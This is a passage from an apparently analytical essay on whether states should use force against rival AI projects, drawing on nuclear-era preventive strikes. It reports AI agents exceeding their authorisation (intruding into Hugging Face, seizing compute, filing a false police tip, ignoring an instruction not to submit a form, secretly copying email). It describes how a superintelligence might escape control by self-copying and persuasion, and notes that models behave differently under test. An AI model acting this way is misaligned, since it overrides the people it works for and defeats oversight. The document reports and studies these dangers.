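Resilience reduces e, on the attacker's side of the strike condition. If a country trains its most important model in one datacenter, a rival can hope to stop the training with a single attack. If the country spreads the work over several sites, with spare power supplies and copies of the model elsewhere, the same attack achieves much less but carries a similar risk of war. A rival that understands this has less reason to attack. The country does not have to threaten anyone or convince its rival that it would act recklessly.

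The strategy has a cost, K, in duplicate equipment and slower construction. Some of that spending would be worthwhile anyway because it would also protect against accidents, criminals and ordinary wars. In March 2026, for example, Iran struck Amazon datacenters in the Gulf during a war with the United States that was not about AGI.

Rideout conflicts with MAIM, under which states hold back because their AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treated the difficulty of protecting datacenters as a source of stability, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want to make damage less effective. If both countries succeeded in doing so, neither could count on sabotage to stop the other, and each would have to accept that the other might reach AGI first. A government that considered this intolerable might attack while its rival was still building its defences. The United States could reduce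 that danger by strengthening its defences gradually and by showing that it was not using them to conceal a bid for dominance.

Resilience also protects less against loss of control than against a rival's attack. A datacenter network that keeps running after a missile strike or a cyberattack would be harder for anyone to shut down if the AI running on it turned out to be misaligned. Its owners would need a reliable way to switch it off, and a foreign government would have to trust them to use it in time.

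## Whether waiting leads to disaster

People who wanted to attack the Soviet Union early predicted that waiting would end in an atomic war or in Soviet rule over the West, and they thought these disasters bad enough to justify starting an atomic war. Neither happened. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States or Western Europe after it got the bomb, and it broke up in 1991. Waiting did lead to other harms. Eastern Europe spent four decades under Soviet domination, and the two sides backed opposing armies in wars that killed millions.

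The peaceful record does not prove the danger was small, because people also survive Russian roulette. It is very good evidence against high estimates of the risk but poor evidence against lower ones.

### What 77 years without nuclear war show

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, r, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The period from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026 is 77 years.

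| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

The world would have needed extraordinary luck to reach 2026 if the yearly risk had been 10 per cent, but only moderate luck if it had been 2 per cent. Someone who thought in 1949 that the three rates were equally likely should now give the lowest a probability of about 76 per cent and the middle one 24 per cent, and almost rule out the highest. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, but only weak evidence against the fear of a small risk every year.

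Bertrand Russell's estimate, six to four in favour of war, falls between these groups. If he meant a war within ten years, that is about 9 per cent a year. But he also allowed a 40 per cent chance of peace, so one peaceful decade hardly refuted him. The peaceful decades that followed did, but only if the danger stayed as high as he thought. A defender could say that the danger peaked in the early 1950s and fell after Stalin died in 1953. That may be true, but then the West could outlast the danger by waiting, which advocates of preventive war had denied.

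While it waited, the West also rearmed, formed an alliance and threatened to retaliate. The record therefore provides little evidence about what would have happened if the West had done nothing. That matters less for judging preventive war, because governments at the time were choosing between attack and deterrence.

Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent, and that deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. This follows if the yearly risk is constant. Even at 0.5 per cent a year, a nuclear war becomes more likely than not after about 138 years. It need not be true if the risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk started at 2 per cent and halved every twenty years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be no more than about 45 per cent. The advocates of preventive war may have been right that a nuclear war would eventually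 come, even if they expected it too soon. But a later war is a weaker reason to fight now, because people have more time to prevent it in other ways.

### The near misses of 1962 and 1983

The yearly figures give every peaceful year the same weight, although some were much more dangerous than others. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member's later account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

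On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

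President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance that the Soviets would go to war over Cuba had been between one in three and even. If the crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, those thirteen days carried about as much risk as 77 years at 0.5 per cent a year. Anyone who accepts his estimate should therefore put the average risk above the lowest rate in the table. But Kennedy's figure was only an impression, and a war over Cuba might not have become nuclear.

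The near misses of 1962 and 1983 can also be a sign that safeguards work, since in both cases someone checked before acting. Advocates of preventive war had expected Moscow to attack deliberately once it had enough bombs, but the danger in these cases was that a frightened officer or government would wrongly believe the other side had already attacked. An American policy of preventive war would have made that belief more reasonable.

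### Whether survivors can trust the record

Some people conclude that a peaceful record shows nothing about the risk of nuclear war, because nobody would be here to examine the record if such a war had killed everyone.

This objection is weak for nuclear war, which would probably have left many survivors. Suppose a war would have left only a tenth as many people to look back on the period. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent, about 0.3 per cent of the people looking back, across all possible outcomes, would see a peaceful record, compared with 0.03 per cent if war did not reduce their number. If the yearly risk were 0.5 per cent, about 96 per cent would see one. Survivorship makes the peaceful record less informative, but the record is still strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent.

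Survival is probably some evidence of how great the risk was, even when the disaster would have killed everyone. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The number of near misses is also evidence, because survivors in a very dangerous world would tend to have had many of them.

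The objection would matter more for a technology that could kill everyone. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there is no record of surviving one. Estimates of p for AI have to come from arguments about how such a system would behave and from the behaviour of much weaker systems.

### Whether humans could deter a superintelligence

Deterrence worked on the Soviet Union because its leaders wanted to survive and the United States could destroy them and their country. A misaligned superintelligence would probably want to survive too. Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and has more power and resources. It might harm people without hating them, only because it wanted resources they needed.

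Humans might have no way to threaten a superintelligent AI. Unlike the Soviet Union, which could not move Moscow, an AI could escape an attack by copying itself to computers around the world. Rendall and colleagues add that it might persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. They compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, and conclude that people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent.

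If this is right, deterrence, which did much to make waiting safe in the 1950s, would be useless once a misaligned superintelligence existed. It might still work on weaker AIs, but Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Like Fearon's gunslingers, each might then have a reason to strike first. Threatening every powerful AI with destruction could make this dilemma worse.

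The Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that nuclear security is mainly about controlling people, through treaties, locks and chains of command, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

Fearon objects to this way of arguing in a chapter for RAND's 2025 collection. He says "vastly exceeds human capabilities" hardly defines superintelligence, since nobody can describe abilities that are assumed to be beyond us. If writers may assume AI has any power the laws of physics allow, he argues, there are endless threats and no defences, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. He takes this as a sign that the premise is useless for making policy. Yudkowsky, by contrast, accepts something close to the policy Fearon describes.

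Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence because it is strange, but it does not give a probability. Fearon does not give one either, since he says he has no considered view on the danger of AI acting on its own.

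### Reasons to expect time for correction

A critic of force can accept that a misaligned superintelligence would be unstoppable and still think p is low. Developers might not build a superintelligence for decades. When they did, its goals might not conflict with ours, or they might have learned to control it. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large existential risk or that it is no such risk. Her finding is a good reason to reject a p of 0.99 or zero, but it is consistent with almost any value in between.

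Whether people can correct their mistakes depends on how quickly AI improves and whether anyone can slow it down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the level of AI capability a developer knows how to handle safely with the level it has reached. Safety research raises the first level, and ordinary AI research raises the second. If the second is about to overtake the first, the developer has to notice and stop. Tests that reveal the danger are of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

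If a race makes AI improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before more powerful ones replace them, but faster progress also gives them more capable AIs to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, partly because competitors would assign most of their people and AIs to getting ahead.

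They also point out that the danger would not come all at once, since the first AGI might be safe and a later, more powerful one might not be. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that researchers have to succeed on the first attempt, because they might learn from early failures that do not kill everyone. But one success would not end the danger.

People can correct course only if they recognise the danger in time, which may be harder with AI than it was with the bomb. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and even then some senior officials did not want to believe it. The Modern War Institute doubts that intelligence agencies will have equivalent evidence of superintelligence. They might not know that a rival, or their own country, had achieved it until some time afterwards.

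### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or programming environment. In 2026 several agents did things their developers had not authorised. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for answers. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until the 19th.

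The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this a significant loss of control, because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI said the behaviour was an unintended result of the agents trying to solve the tests. Both can be right, because an agent can do serious damage without having ambitions of its own. Rendall and colleagues worry specifically about systems that pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody wanted.

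Other incidents were smaller. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in October. Its agents had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. In November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was not certain why it had written them.

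Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that breaks rules, hides its intentions and is too capable for anyone to stop. These agents are evidence that an AI can break rules, and perhaps weak evidence that it can hide its intentions. They did not prevent people from investigating or responding. But OpenAI did not notice that something was wrong until six days after the intrusion ended, and a more capable system could do far more in that time.

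Several American banks have since responded by restricting what their agents can access and how long they can run, and by preparing to keep operating if they need to shut one down, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They did so even though no bank had been affected, which is the kind of correction that critics of force hope for. The restrictions protect the banks against agents like today's, but an AI that could recognise the restrictions and plan around them would be a much harder test. Rendall and colleagues note that leading systems can already often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour.

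### How fast AI was improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds how long the tasks are, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, a rate that would multiply them by eight in a year.

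Several statisticians and bloggers have checked the calculation. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If the trend continues, an error of that size changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

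Whether METR's tasks resemble real work matters much more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that the abilities needed for AI research were improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the AIs did less well where success depended on judgment. When METR asked the AIs to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

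The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that it can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts had predicted. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had not published the same detail.

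METR found the strongest evidence in the other direction at Anthropic, where it studied internal data for eleven weeks before publishing its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a set of benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration. Humans still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

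Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists important reservations. METR thought the true rate of progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Four years of progress at the old rate would take about two years and one month at 1.9 times that rate, and between sixteen months and just over three years across METR's range.

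In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report to mean that a full intelligence recursion could be less than a year away, though he adds that the estimates may be wrong and that bottlenecks could appear. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this to happen much sooner, according to Rendall and colleagues, but well-informed people still disagree by decades.

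#### What the evidence implies for p

For any period, p is roughly the chance that someone builds a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe nobody can prevent. If the first chance is 0.2 and the second is 0.25, p is 0.05. Someone who reads METR's report and raises the first to 0.6 triples p to 0.15, without having learned anything about whether the AI would be controllable. Most of the measurements from 2026 concern the first chance. The incidents are only indirect evidence about the second, because the agents involved were far from superintelligent.

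Whether to use force now also depends on what a government would risk by waiting another year. If there is a 2 per cent chance of superintelligence in that year, and a one-in-four chance that it would be catastrophic, waiting carries a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. That is a serious risk, equal to the lowest yearly rate in the nuclear table. But it is much smaller than the chance of disaster over several decades, and the government could use the year to learn more or reach an agreement. A year would be too long to wait, however, if an unstoppable AI were only a few months away.

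### Whether a lead in AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

A state that fears a rival's obedient superintelligence is making a different prediction, that the rival will become strong enough to dominate it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what this would require. The AI would have to increase the rival's military power very suddenly, because otherwise other states could keep up. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is very dangerous to coerce.

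Leopold Aschenbrenner expects such a leap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might weaken deterrence. AI could search intelligence data for hidden missiles and submarines, and large numbers of autonomous weapons could attack them or the systems that control them. If one side could find all the other's weapons, it could attack with much less fear of retaliation.

Fearon doubts that this would work against a country that had prepared for it. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. An enormous increase in American wealth or conventional power would not change that. AI could change it only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed every weapon that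 could be used to retaliate or an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike, which nobody can rehearse, would depend on thousands of steps. With 5,000 essential steps, each 99.99 per cent reliable, the strike would succeed only about 61 per cent of the time. A real plan would include backups, but the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success.

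Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence might not stop a nuclear attack. If drug smugglers can get large shipments into a country, a government could smuggle in small nuclear bombs. Russia has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon admits that such countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. He also makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of leaders or officers, and offers no defence against it.

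His argument is convincing for a lead of months or a few years, as long as the other side has time to adapt. The Modern War Institute similarly concludes that any decisive advantage in the contest between hiding weapons and finding them might be brief and hard to recognise. AI may learn to detect a submarine from tiny disturbances in the water, but it can also run fleets of decoys that sound like submarines.

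Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two other reasons to doubt that a rival would be left far behind. The most advanced AI might easily defeat the AI of 2025 but not a competitor one or two steps behind. The competitor could also steal the leader's model, since AI companies cannot yet protect their systems against the best-equipped intelligence agencies. Both points count against Bostrom's example, in which a lead of a few months becomes permanent, although a sudden enough improvement could still produce that result.

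Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can predict the outcome. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's list of countermeasures does not refute this argument, because it includes only methods that people can think of. But the same ignorance also gives people little reason to be confident that the first country to build a superintelligence would dominate the rest.

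A government might also attack because it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same RAND collection, and Fearon accepts that fear of a first strike could be dangerous during a crisis. The prospect of a rival's AI could therefore lead to nuclear war even if the AI could never have disarmed anyone. This makes disaster more likely if no one uses force, but threats against the rival's datacenters would add to the same fear.

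Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to overpower the armed forces of a nuclear superpower could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control. Losing control is most likely during the sudden leap in ability that dominance would require. An American official who wants to bomb Chinese datacenters to avoid Chinese domination therefore has to believe both that the AI would be powerful enough to defeat the United States and that China could still control it. If Fearon is right to doubt the first, losing the race would leave the United States roughly where it was after August 1949, with a stronger rival and a deterrent that still worked.

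## Whether force would work, and what it would cost

Even someone who expects waiting to end in disaster has to show that an attack would help. In the strike condition, that depends on e, the share of the danger that force would remove, and C, the cost of using force. No government has bombed a datacenter to stop a training run, so nobody has measured e or C for AI. The closest evidence comes from cases where governments attacked, or considered attacking, the few sites in a nuclear programme that could make the material for a bomb.

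### The study of an attack on China, 1963–1964

By 1963 the United States expected China to test an atomic bomb soon, and President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe what followed in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history based on declassified files. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs drew up a plan to bomb the Chinese sites with conventional weapons, and other officials considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan.

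Robert Johnson, of the State Department's planning staff, studied possible action against China's nuclear sites and advised against it in 1964. He expected even a successful attack to put the sites out of action for only about four or five years. He also thought a Chinese bomb would matter less than Kennedy had feared, because China would be very unlikely to use a small arsenal against a country that could destroy it. In other words, he thought both e and L were too low to justify the risk of war.

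An attack might also have missed an important target. American analysts thought that a plant at Baotou contained a reactor for making plutonium, which they expected the first Chinese bomb to use. The bomb instead used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, in a plant they had not thought was ready. Bombing based on the analysts' priorities might have left China with enough material for a test.

In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China carried out the test on 16 October and has never used a nuclear weapon in war. Waiting did contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, since India built a bomb partly in response and China later helped Pakistan build one.

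### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before Iraq was due to start it. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French technician. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back at Israel.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on interviews with Iraqi scientists and their written accounts. It finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi leaders had been interested in a bomb before the raid, but they had not committed the people and money to build one. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar took charge of a secret effort to enrich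 uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who later defected, claimed that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, but other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of what he said.

Enriching uranium was slower and harder than making plutonium in a reactor, and Iraq managed the work badly. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that ten years after the raid, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. In her view, the attack replaced a limited danger that outsiders could see with a larger, hidden one.

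Defenders of the raid argue that Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway. Hal Brands and David Palkki support this in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), which draws on Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003. The records show that, from the late 1970s, Saddam hoped a bomb would let him fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of Israeli nuclear weapons. If he was already determined to get a bomb, the raid took away one route and forced him to spend ten years on a harder one. France never rebuilt the reactor. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli air force commander of 1981 for making his job easier.

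Saddam's ambition makes it less likely that the raid created the danger, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence of what Iraq did to pursue that ambition matters more for estimating any delay. Historians don't agree on how long that delay was. The raid delayed Iraq by many years if Saddam would soon have expelled the French and used Osirak to make plutonium. If he would have left the reactor under inspection and put off a serious weapons effort, the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

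The secret programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let inspectors in. An official survey of the air campaign found that American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Bombing had damaged some of them, but inspectors found and dismantled much of what the planners had not known about.

The Israeli attack on Syria worked much better. On the night of 5–6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The CIA later said the building contained a nearly completed reactor, built with North Korean help and suitable for making plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared away the ruins and put up another building.

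Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found firm evidence that it tried to build another reactor. Israel kept quiet about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad to pretend he had nothing to avenge. Syria had also relied on North Korea for the reactor, had few experts who could have started again alone, and was in a civil war from 2011. So e was probably close to 1 for Syria, at least so far. But Israel identified the reactor only after about six years of construction, and might have missed it altogether.

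### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had a much larger programme than Iraq or Syria, and its own scientists could run it. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025, and the United States then bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended international inspections.

Before that war, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The bombing therefore added between three and nine months. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and two months of the new war did not change the estimate.

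These figures seem small given how much the attackers destroyed. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the strikes destroyed Iran's only plant for turning ore into concentrated uranium, its only plant for turning that into the gas that centrifuges enrich, and its main plant for making uranium metal. They probably also wrecked many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow. Israel also killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists.

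But Iran had already done most of the slow work. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment, and much of this was probably in tunnels at Isfahan that the bombing did not destroy. With that material, Iran would not need to mine ore or make new gas. It also had nearly 4,000 idle centrifuges when the attack came, and some may still work. The European Council on Foreign Relations adds that Iran has probably trained too many scientists for bombing to eliminate its nuclear knowledge.

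The estimate may understate the effect of the attacks, because American agencies watch the Isfahan tunnels and say they could detect an attempt to dig out the uranium. American aircraft could then bomb the excavation. If the agencies are right, Iran cannot safely use its quickest route to a bomb. This works only as long as the United States keeps watching and is prepared to attack again, and it does not stop Iran from using uranium it may have moved elsewhere.

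The 2026 war is also a limited test of bombing a nuclear program, since the American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and arms factories. Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant. Some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely. In August 2026 Iran might still have had enough uranium for ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

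Iran responded much as Iraq had after Osirak. In February 2026, the Israeli research centre Alma reported that Iran was sealing tunnel entrances at Isfahan, speeding up work on deep sites near Natanz, and moving centrifuges to places that could survive another attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*. Hardliners called more openly for a bomb and for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the attackers killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, his son Mojtaba succeeded him. US intelligence agencies believed Mojtaba was more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

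The attacks also made it harder to know what Iran was doing. By June 2026 IAEA inspectors had gone almost a year without access to Iran's enriched uranium, and the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material (Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*). Even if inspectors return, they may be unable to establish where all of it has been. A government planning another attack would have less reliable information than it had before the first one.

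The consequences were far worse than those of the strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. It also caused a global energy crisis by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A truce in April did not settle the war. In September, Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported new American assessments that Iran had learned how much leverage the strait gave it and might prolong the conflict or escalate.

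### From a delay to a lower risk

Most attacks on nuclear programmes have bought time, if they have achieved anything. A delay lowers the risk of an eventual catastrophe only if someone uses it well or circumstances improve. Let s be the chance that an attack causes a serious delay, and g the chance that the delay leads to a lasting solution, such as an agreement or a new government. Let b be the share of the original probability that the attack adds by making the target more determined or secretive. Then, roughly,

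e = s × g − b.

If s is 0.8 and g is 0.25, the attack removes a fifth of the danger when b is zero and a twentieth when b is 0.15. If b is more than 0.2, the attack increases the danger. Scholars who disagree about Osirak disagree mainly about b. For Iran, the American estimates suggest that s is lower than photographs of the ruins imply, and the response suggests that b is above zero. In Syria, civil war may have done more than the attack to make the delay permanent, which would put g close to 1 for reasons planners could not have counted on.

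Delay might be worth more with AI, because researchers could use an extra year to learn how to control powerful systems, while an extra year did nothing to make an Iraqi bomb safer. This gives Yudkowsky and MIRI a reason to expect a higher g than in the nuclear cases. The advantage disappears if other developers keep going. If the United States bombed Chinese datacenters while American companies continued at full speed, the attack would barely change when the world reached superintelligence. It might still keep China from getting there first, but it would hardly reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

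In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns in when governments choose to attack nuclear facilities. Their dataset covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, such facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. The attacks include Allied raids on German-controlled heavy-water production in Norway during the Second World War and Iraq's bombing of Iranian reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Kreps included attacks that governments considered but did not make, because leaving them out could give a false picture of what makes leaders want to attack.

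They find that a state is more likely to attack or consider attacking if it has fought the other country before, if that country is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests differ widely. All three make a future bomb look more threatening. To some extent, they also describe how American officials see China, which the United States fought in Korea. These factors help explain why a state would want to attack, but they are weak evidence about whether an attack would work. The targets studied also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the pattern cannot show how likely a government with the same motives would be to attack a country that could.

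### Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters

In March 2026 governments first saw in detail what happens to large commercial datacenters in a war. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, divides its datacenters into regions. Each region has several availability zones, each made up of one or more datacenters. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, customers who keep copies in another can carry on.

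On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, AWS said falling "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of its datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. The next day it said drones had directly struck two sites there, and a drone landing near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it (Fortune (2026)). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. AWS warned at once that recovery would be slow because the damage was physical (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

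Recovery was slower than the first reports suggested. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026)).

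This is good evidence that datacenters are fragile. A small number of drones, one of which did not hit its building, caused a series of failures that AWS had not repaired six months later. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its system of separate zones could withstand. Engineers had designed that system for accidents, which seldom hit several zones in the same month.

Iran's strikes did much less harm to customers' computing than to Amazon's datacenters. After the first attack on Bahrain, AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most did so before the region failed in April. The outages affected some banking, but customers could use backups or other services elsewhere, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

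AWS has many other regions, and ordinary businesses need only a small part of one. A developer training the largest AI models would have more trouble moving, because it may need almost all the suitable chips it can get. The case is therefore a fairly good guide to how long a bombed datacenter takes to repair, but it probably overstates how well protected an AI developer would be.

The attacks have already changed plans for AI data centres in the Gulf. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials are likely to split the rest of the project among several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42, the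 Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned and did not confirm the changes.

### What makes a large training run easy to stop

Developers train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. They put most of these chips close together because slow connections would leave chips waiting for data, so an attacker has only a few important buildings to hit. Oscar Delaney, who earlier joined Peter Wildeford in criticising MAIM, still describes AI computing power as very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*).

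The buildings are also hard to hide. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project, is meant to use 1 gigawatt when complete, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Almost all that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to release outside. Satellites can photograph the power lines, substations and cooling equipment, and an attacker can disable this equipment without reaching the chips. Large transformers are made to order and can take years to replace.

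The supply of chips is also concentrated. A large share of the most advanced ones comes from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A country that lost 100,000 chips in an attack could not easily replace them if the suppliers refused to sell. This makes an attack more effective, but it also strengthens alternatives such as export controls. If those controls can keep a rival short of chips, bombing the chips would add less benefit.

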